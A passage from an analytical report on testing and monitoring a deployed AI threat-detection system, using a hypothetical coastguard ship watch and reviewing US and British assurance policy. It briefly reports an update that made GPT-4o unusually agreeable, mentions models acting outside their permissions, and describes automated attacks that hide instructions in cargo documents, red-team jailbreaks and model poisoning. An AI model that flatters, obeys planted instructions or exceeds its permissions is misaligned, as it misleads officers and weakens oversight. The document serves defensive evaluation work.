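The alarm also doesn't show whether the change is harmful. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) ran conformal martingales on a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10 per cent, and only a small fraction of the runs detected it. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to adapt to mild shifts and raise an alarm only for serious ones. In their example, WATCH monitors a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It adapts if the patients become somewhat younger, but if a new microbe makes children unusually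 ill, it raises an alarm and identifies a changed link between age and illness as the cause.

WATCH requires each patient's outcome. The coastguard could therefore use it only on questions whose answers are soon known, such as whether a ship enters a certain port within ten days.

### Reviewing cases the system let go

Reviewing a random sample of the ships that raised no alarm would find very few missed threats, for the same reason that random boardings would find few threats. At 50 reviews a day, officers would find about one missed threat every five years.

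The alarms that the language model clears are a much better place to look. It clears about 992 a day, of which an average of 0.9 are real threats. Checking a random 50 of them each day would take about four hours, and the sample would include a real threat about once every 22 days.

The coastguard can also sample more heavily from tracks that scored just below the detector's threshold. If officers review one in ten of those and one in 10,000 of the rest, each threat they find in the first group represents about ten threats, and each one in the second group represents about 10,000. A smuggler who has learned to look ordinary will be in the second group, where the officers will almost never find him. Even if his track is sampled, the officers may not be able to tell from the records that he is a smuggler.

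### Seeded cases

Seeded cases measure the detection rate directly and quickly. The earlier test gave officers two seeded threats a day. The detector can be tested with more, because software can remove most of them before they reach an officer.

If the coastguard adds 20 known test tracks a day, it should expect 18 hits at a detection rate of 90 per cent and 14 if the rate falls to 70 per cent. At 90 per cent, the standard deviation of the daily count is √(20 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 1.34, so 14 hits is about three standard deviations below normal. A detector still working at 90 per cent would get 14 or fewer hits about one day in 90, while one working at 70 per cent would do so on 58 per cent of days.

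A CUSUM chart is more reliable than a judgement based on one day. The coastguard could keep a running total, adding each day's misses and subtracting three, but never letting it fall below zero, and investigate when the total exceeds six. This would give a false signal about once every four or five years. It would detect a fall to 70 per cent in two or three days on average, and a fall to 80 per cent in about a week.

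All of this depends on the test tracks resembling real threats. If they are too easy to detect, the detector may keep flagging all of them while missing subtler smugglers. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends that the weapon images airports add to X-rays come from a large library representative of the items screeners have to find. Test tracks also need to vary, because twenty copies of one smuggler's voyage would only test whether the detector catches that voyage.

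Seeded cases also go out of date. In the earlier example, half of the smugglers adapted and the true detection rate fell to 55 per cent, but test tracks copied from older smugglers would still have shown 90 per cent. Seeded cases can therefore reveal a fault in the system, but they can reveal a change in the adversary only if somebody keeps adding cases that use new methods. The best sources for these are red-team voyages and smugglers whom the system missed but the coastguard found by other means.

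The test tracks should enter at the start of the data feed, so they pass through the same software that prepares real tracks. Their scores also have to stay out of the store of normal scores, or the detector will gradually learn to treat the test tracks as harmless.

### When the model changes under the same name

An agency that uses a model on a supplier's servers may not know that the model has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists what a supplier can alter without changing a model's name, including its weights, standing instructions, misuse filters and the software that runs it. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied.

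Choosing a model version with a fixed date in its name doesn't guarantee that its configuration will stay the same. OpenAI attaches a label to answers that identifies the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this label over two months, for six model names. They concluded that none of the names, including the dated ones, referred to a stable enough configuration. When the label changes, earlier tests may have covered a different configuration, though a new label doesn't prove that the model's answers have changed.

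Suppliers can also be unaware of a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Chauvin and colleagues offer a cheap way for customers to check whether a model has changed. They look for prompts where the two most likely first tokens (words or parts of words) of the model's answer have almost the same probability. Even a tiny change in the model can shift the odds between the two, so customers can repeat these prompts regularly and compare the answers. They tried the method on 131 services from 34 providers and found suitable prompts for most of the services. In laboratory tests, it cost about a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest method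 that uses only the model's answers.

Such prompts depend on the particular model, so a customer may have to find new ones after each change to it. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one set of prompts for every model. Neither method shows whether a change affects threat assessments, but if either signals a change, the agency has reason to rerun its own tests. An agency that runs the model on its own machines can freeze the weights, and then mainly has to control its own changes to the prompts, databases and software.

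### Testing an update

An agency should decide again whether to approve the model each time a new version is released, because a model can improve on average and still get worse at the task the agency needs it for. The most efficient test is to run the old and new versions on the same cases.

The coastguard might have kept records of 500 flagged ships whose purpose it later learned. The current language model might judge 450 of them correctly and the new version 438.

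| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current version right | 430 | 20 |
| Current version wrong | 8 | 42 |

Accuracy falls by 2.4 percentage points, from 90 to 87.6 per cent. A fall this small could easily have been due to chance if the versions had been tested on two separate sets of 500 ships (p = 0.23). McNemar's test is more sensitive because it uses only the 28 ships on which the versions differ. The old version was right on 20 of these and the new version on 8, whereas two equally good versions should each be right on about 14. The test statistic is (20 − 8)² / (20 + 8), or 5.1, which gives a p-value of about 0.02, and an exact calculation gives 0.04. The new version is therefore probably worse, and the 95 per cent interval for the fall in accuracy is 0.3 to 4.5 points.

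The overall figure can hide a much more serious loss. Suppose 30 of the 500 ships were real threats and the current version recognised 27. If six of the 20 ships that only the new version got wrong were threats, and none of the eight that only it got right were, it would recognise 21, and the detection rate would fall from 90 to 70 per cent. The coastguard should compare the versions on threats and harmless ships separately.

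A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that an update is safe. If the new version had introduced 12 errors and corrected 8, the p-value would be 0.37, but the fall in accuracy could still be as large as 2.6 points. The coastguard should decide beforehand how large a fall it would accept, then approve the update only if the confidence interval rules out anything larger. It should also compare each new version with the one it first approved. Otherwise, five successive updates could each lower accuracy by one point and still be approved.

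These tests could take days, but official approval takes much longer. War on the Rocks reports that an authorisation to operate, which certifies that a system is secure enough for a government network, can take 12 to 18 months. If a supplier releases a new version every three months, the approved one will be four to six versions behind before anyone can use it. An old version isn't necessarily worse for the task, and the test evidence still applies to it, but attackers have had longer to study it and the supplier may stop supporting it.

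Congress has written continuous authorisation into law, which could shorten the wait. The Pentagon's rule on adopting new models within 30 days of release also creates pressure to shorten the tests. A practical compromise is to approve the test procedure in advance, so that the coastguard can run it as soon as a new version arrives. If that version fixes a serious security flaw, the coastguard could use it before the full test is complete, but bar it from clearing alarms.

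### What the monitoring plan has to settle in advance

The NIST survey *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society. Workshop participants reported a lack of trusted standards, and some asked how to set baselines or what to do once a monitor finds something. The survey gives agencies a useful list of questions, but it doesn't supply the thresholds.

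The point at which a system is paused should depend on what would replace it. If the coastguard paused the language model and didn't have enough officers to review every alarm, it would have to use the detector's stricter threshold, which catches 60 per cent of threats. If officers then act on 80 per cent of those threats, the coastguard finds 48 per cent of all threats, compared with 65 per cent when everything works. Pausing the language model therefore improves detection only if the model passes on less than about two-thirds of the threats it receives, instead of the usual 90 per cent.

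| Signal | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's misses on seeded tracks | CUSUM total above 6 | Investigate the same day |
| Language model's results on seeded threats | Passes on fewer than two-thirds over a week | Pause the model and use the stricter detector threshold |
| Number of alarms | CUSUM total above 150 | Check the data feeds and look for decoy ships |
| Answers to the daily test prompts | Any change beyond normal variation | Stop the model clearing alarms until it has passed the stored cases |
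| Actions outside the model's permissions | One | Stop the model at once, as the October 2026 incident practices advise |

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes NIST's advice that deployment should "cease in a safe manner" when a risk is unacceptable. For the ship watch, that requires a fallback that works when the coastguard needs it. The coastguard should run the fallback on the same seeded tracks as the main system, and officers should work a full shift with the fallback every few months. The Pentagon took longer than its six-month deadline to remove Claude from Maven, and few agencies would have six months' warning of a fault.

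Logs have to be complete enough to replay a decision. For each ship, they should contain the original track, the documents the model read, its answer, the officer's decision, and the versions of the model, the prompt and the alarm threshold. They also have to be kept long enough to investigate missed threats. If these come to light after six months, a coastguard that deletes its logs after 90 days won't have the records it needs to find out why it missed them. Rao and colleagues report that records are often scattered across several systems, and that monitoring can itself endanger privacy and security. A spy who obtained a complete log of the ship watch could learn what the coastguard can detect, so the log needs as much protection as the system.

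The contract should require the supplier to announce changes, including those to filters and hardware, before making them, and to keep the old version available until the agency has finished testing. That would also let the agency return to the old version if the new one fails in use. Because suppliers can't announce faults they haven't noticed, the coastguard still needs its own daily prompts.

Agencies should be wary of buying a monitoring product on its reputation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 publications that present a monitoring method or tool. Only nine evaluated it on a live system, and 45 contained no formal evaluation. To run its own trial, the coastguard can have testers secretly weaken a copy of the detector, or cut off one receiver's data, and record how many days pass before anyone notices.

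## Who is responsible for assurance, and are they able to do it?

In the United States, commanders and agency heads are accountable for the AI systems they use, and senior defence and intelligence officials have orders to write common methods for testing those systems. But the main presidential memorandum on the subject doesn't specify which office must test each system before a mission depends on it. The two Pentagon offices best placed to do this have lost staff while the department tries to adopt new models faster.

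### What the June 2026 memorandum orders

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies have to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay", adapt commercial and open-source technology to their missions, and assure that the results are reliable and lawful. Commanders, directors and agency heads remain accountable for protecting privacy and civil liberties.

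The assurance pillar also requires agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to stop suppliers from disabling or changing a system without the government's approval. In the hypothetical ship watch, a clause like this would stop the supplier from deciding on its own to switch off the language model during a dispute or replace it with a newer version.

Several tasks have deadlines, which run from 5 June 2026.

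| Task | Who has to do it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September |
| Plan for computing resources, which should include an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget director, with defence, energy and intelligence officials | 3 September |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | The Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and the NSA director | 3 October |
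| Standard TEVV methods | The Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and the DNI | 3 October |

Neither the strategy nor the TEVV methods seem to be public as of late October 2026. The officials may still have met their deadline, because the memorandum only requires them to submit both documents to the White House for review before publication. It also allows classified versions of the methods. But a coastguard planning its tests this autumn would have to choose its own methods unless somebody gave it a copy. The test range may take longer, because it depends on Congress funding it.

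The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the four pillars to become requirements in government contracts. Outsiders can't enforce the memorandum itself in court, because it creates no legal rights against the government.

### Rules for the intelligence agencies

US intelligence agencies already had similar duties under federal law. The statute, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". It also gave the DNI until 22 December 2024 to set minimum guidelines for evaluating models. The guidelines must cover when to retrain or retire a model, how to enforce performance targets in supplier contracts, and what documents to give auditors. They apply as far as possible to public models that agencies host on classified networks. The statute's examples of common uses are machine translation and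 object recognition, whose outputs are much easier to mark right or wrong than a threat assessment.

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains more detailed rules. (ODNI is the DNI's office, and an ICD is a directive to all the intelligence agencies.) An intelligence agency that ran a system like the ship watch would have to:

- enter both models in a shared registry and track their origin throughout their use;
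- audit the system periodically and keep testing it for unexpected changes in performance;
- give at least 30 days' notice of a planned change that could seriously harm another agency's work;
- let its staff challenge and reject the model's findings, while holding them responsible for the analysis they produce.

For unexpected changes, such as those a supplier makes without telling the agency, the directive requires notice as soon as practicable.

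The directive also relies on a rescinded memorandum. Its risk framework must include, at a minimum, the practices set by NSM-25, the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance, and required agencies to update their policies to match the new memorandum. Until ODNI amends the directive, it is unclear which minimum practices still bind an agency. The statute's testing duties remain in force because a president can't repeal a statute by memorandum.

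The directive allows the chief AI officer to issue common standards, and an assurance standard for the whole intelligence community would be issued under this power. In March, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that the office was developing a policy framework and standards, with the stated aim of speeding adoption. No assurance standard seems to be public yet. In January, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) asked industry for new ideas and best practices, which suggests that the agency did not consider its existing methods sufficient.

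### Mystic Depot

The government's most specific plan for testing AI is a project called Mystic Depot. In March 2026, ODNI and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, began looking for an "evaluation harness" (DefenseScoop, 2026), which is software that connects to a model, runs tests on it and records the results. Companies had until 24 March to respond.

The government also wanted ways to create benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work. According to ExecutiveGov, the benchmarks have to resist gaming, distinguish between levels of performance and use open models to set a fair baseline. Peck adds that their designers should identify what matters for a mission, break it into tasks testers can measure, and decide what counts as a good score.

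For the ship watch, the mission might be to decide which flagged ships deserve a patrol. The measurable tasks could include matching a ship to the right registry entry, tracing its owner and estimating the probability that it is a threat. The harness would then make the work harder in three ways that the announcement describes:

- It would simulate a degraded network. Testers could cut off the satellite radar for six hours and see whether the model still clears ships that it should pass to an officer.
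- It would attack the model automatically, for instance by hiding instructions in cargo documents.
- It would compare officers alone, the model alone and the two together, and record the officers' workload as well as their accuracy.

These are the right things to test, and the government wants to repeat the tests whenever a new model comes out. Automated attacks are the weakest part of the plan. Yin and colleagues' new program broke an OpenAI model that could have passed a harness running only stored attacks, so human red teams would have to keep adding new ones.

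The coastguard would also still have to collect the test cases itself, because the harness can't supply them. And a call for proposals shows only what the government wants to buy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon has no standardised, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety, especially for open-ended uses such as writing threat assessments.

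### The NSA as a tester of models

The NSA has several of the new responsibilities. It has a part in the strategy and the TEVV methods, and a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing AI models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. An executive order of 2 June created a framework for assessing frontier models (DeCesare, 2026, *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean*). A later memorandum made the NSA director the National Manager for national security systems, with power to issue emergency directives to agencies and regularly assess their security (HSToday, *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*).

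Central testing avoids duplicated work, because if the NSA finds that a model leaks its instructions or helps with hacking, every agency can use the result. But the NSA can't tell the coastguard whether the same model reads Greek registry entries correctly or dismisses smugglers in fishing boats, since testing for that requires the coastguard's own cases. A company can also decline to take part in central testing, and an agency that wants to use the model it is testing has a reason to be lenient.

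The NSA is also reorganising. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* reports that a new structure, with a centre focused on AI, should reach full capacity in January 2027. That is three months after the deadline for the strategy and the methods.

### Has testing capacity fallen behind adoption?

A War on the Rocks article argues that the Pentagon is adopting models faster than it can evaluate them. According to the article, the department's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, but leaves the method to later guidance. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that aren't set by statute.

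The Pentagon normally tests a system in two stages. While engineers are still building the system, developmental testing checks whether it meets its specification. Operational testing gives the system to ordinary users in realistic conditions to find out whether it does the job. Congress created an independent office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee operational testing.

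War on the Rocks reports that Hegseth ordered that office's staff cut roughly in half in May 2025, within seven days. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, and it has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The article's other candidate for the work, the Pentagon's responsible AI office, began building clearer test processes in spring 2026 but then lost staff to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order.

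A 14 October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, supports the claim about staffing. According to NPR's account of the report, carried by KJZZ as *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Pentagon's responsible AI division received permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the Pentagon as a whole also shed about 10 per cent of its civilian staff in 2025, without consistently analysing the effect on readiness.

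GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Most projects had at least begun to follow the guidelines, and some were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to generalise from. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten not knowing about monitoring would be consistent with anything from 7 to 65 per cent of all projects.

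War on the Rocks is less reliable on the contents of NSPM-11. It claims the memorandum requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but the published text contains no such rule. Its only 30-day limit is for reporting waivers that let an agency keep a contract it would otherwise have to end. The claim may come from confusing the memorandum with the January strategy. A classified annex to the memorandum could contain a deployment deadline, but outsiders can't check.

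The memorandum names the officials who have to write the strategy and the testing methods, but it doesn't say who must apply those methods to a particular system. The article is therefore only partly right that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance, but it is right that the memorandum provides no money.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that evaluation capacity is short, though nobody has published how many evaluations the Pentagon needs or completes. The workload is growing. If each of the eight companies cleared for classified networks released a new version every three months, the department would have 32 versions a year to test, each of them separately for every mission that used it. Adoption is not fully on schedule either. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

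More testers alone wouldn't solve the problem. According to the article, a security clearance takes most of a year, and accrediting a Pentagon computing facility takes six to eighteen months, or more than two years if the facility is classified or complex. The department often can't use data from its own operations to train AI because it doesn't secure the right to do so in its contracts.

### The case for speed

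Officials argue that delay also leads to lost lives and lost advantage. KJZZ reports that Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". ExecutiveBiz quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe as saying that "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach". The White House's *Fact Sheet* says that earlier policy left forces dependent on single suppliers. The Pentagon's trouble replacing Claude supports that point, although each extra supplier also adds more models to test.

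The strength of the argument depends on what the system replaces. Suppose officers working alone find 2 of the ship watch's 10 daily smugglers, and would find 6.5 with the system. Each month of testing before launch would then let about 135 more smugglers through. If they are carrying cigarettes, the coastguard might reasonably launch early, keep an officer in charge of every patrol and monitor the results closely.

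The argument is much weaker for updates. Suppose a new language model would raise the number of smugglers found from 6.5 to 6.7 a day. A month's delay would then let only six more through. But if the new model passed on 70 per cent of threats instead of 90, as in the earlier comparison of two versions, the system would find only about 5 smugglers a day and let through 43 more a month.

If monitoring would take a month to reveal a serious fault in an update, a month of testing is worth the delay when more than about one update in eight has such a fault. A three-day test is worth the delay when more than about one in 70 does. A 30-day deadline therefore leaves plenty of time for a coastguard that already has its test cases, staff and procedure, but one that first has to assemble them will either miss the deadline or skip the test.

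This calculation also assumes that a mistake does no more harm than missing a load of cigarettes, so it doesn't justify a hurried test for a system that can fire on someone.

### Two views of the memorandum

EPIC, a privacy campaign group, thinks NSPM-11 removes safeguards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that NSM-25 came with a framework that banned certain uses, listed high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 promises to respect civil liberties but contains no such framework. EPIC also objects that the text refers to the privacy and liberties of "American citizens", because the constitution protects non-citizens in the country too.

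Nguyen and Horowitz are more favourable to the memo in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who also ran the aircraft experiments on automation bias, sees more continuity than change. He welcomes the emphasis on human accountability, which people in both parties have long supported, but doubts whether this White House will respect the checks that make accountability work.

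EPIC is right about what the memorandum leaves out, and the omission matters for assurance. An evaluator can check whether an agency has carried out a required impact assessment or used a model for a banned purpose, but a general promise to follow the law leaves much less to check. The governance policy due on 3 September could have restored some minimum practices, since the memorandum says the policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. A fair judgement of the new approach therefore has to include that policy.

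Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says the government depends on technology that it neither built nor owns. He sees the memorandum as an attempt to adopt AI quickly while building the means to trust it, and warns that a standard is only as good as the ability to verify it. He wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and write the main safeguards into law. The funding would address the complaint about money in War on the Rocks, and a later president couldn't undo the legislation with another memorandum.

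### Who may limit a model's use, and who may examine it

Nguyen points out that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon combined two questions: who controls a model after delivery, and what the government may do with it.

NSPM-11 gives control to the government but does not settle who decides which uses are acceptable. Congress can ban a use by law, and the courts can decide what the law means. The president and the defence secretary can set stricter rules but can also withdraw them. A supplier can set limits in its contract only if the government agrees to them, and the government can buy from another supplier instead.

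Anthropic wanted two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which raise different problems for assurance. No test of the model could settle whether the government may carry out mass surveillance, because that is mainly a matter of law and values. Whether a model should control a weapon depends partly on how reliable it is. If a supplier prohibits a use because it lacks evidence that the model is reliable enough, the prohibition works as a safety warning, and an agency that overrides it needs its own evidence.

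War on the Rocks argues that the memorandum now rewards suppliers that impose fewer limits, while the Pentagon can't independently check their products. The memorandum does order agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. It doesn't mention limits on use, so it is an inference that limits like Anthropic's would count, although the Council on Foreign Relations reads the clause the same way. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing and evaluation, so a coastguard could ask to keep running a banned supplier's model to compare it with its replacement.

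A supplier that accepts every lawful use may still refuse to show an evaluator anything. What the evaluator needs depends on the question.

| Question about the model | What the supplier has to provide |
|---|---|
| How many threats does it recognise? | A fixed version that the agency can run on its own cases without the supplier keeping them |
| Did it train on those cases? | The training data, or at least the date when training ended |
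| Has anyone poisoned it? | The training data and the weights, though even these can't rule it out |
| What else affects its answers? | The standing instructions and filters that the supplier has added |
| How well does it resist attack? | Full red-team reports and permission to attack it |

The memorandum's contract terms cover control of the system but give evaluators no right to any of this evidence. The statute on intelligence agencies does require minimum documentation for products they buy from third parties. For other agencies, the safest time to ask for the evidence is before signing, while the supplier still wants the contract. The Turing Institute's system card could serve as the list of requests.

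Contracts should also specify who reports a fault. In a system like the ship watch, one company might supply the language model, another the cloud service and a third the software that connects them, and each could assume that another will tell the coastguard. Participants in a NIST workshop in May called for stronger contract terms on reporting incidents and on suppliers' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov. Agencies could learn from one another's contracts. GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four departments, including the Pentagon, and recommended that all four collect and share the lessons, which they agreed to do.

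### Britain

Britain also makes the users of AI systems responsible for them. The Ministry of Defence's main rules are in JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI, and senior officers oversee responsible use in their own parts of the ministry. Those officers report on their own progress in the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). GAO's report on the Pentagon is stronger evidence in one respect, because GAO is not part of the department it examined.

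Britain has useful expertise outside the ministry, at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. But neither AISI's tests of a model nor the NSA's can replace a test on the user's own mission.

In either country, a specialist testing company could do some of this work, but it would face several barriers. Its staff need security clearances before they can read the coastguard's files, and a small company may not be able to pay them while they wait. The company also needs examples of confirmed threats to test on, which the coastguard may be unwilling to let out of its building. It has little reason to hire people and get them cleared unless agencies regularly pay for independent tests.

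An agency can lower these barriers by clearing a few outside evaluators in advance, letting them work on its own machines, and setting aside money for testing in every AI contract. The agency should choose and pay the evaluators itself, since an evaluator that depends on the supplier for future work has a reason to overlook problems.
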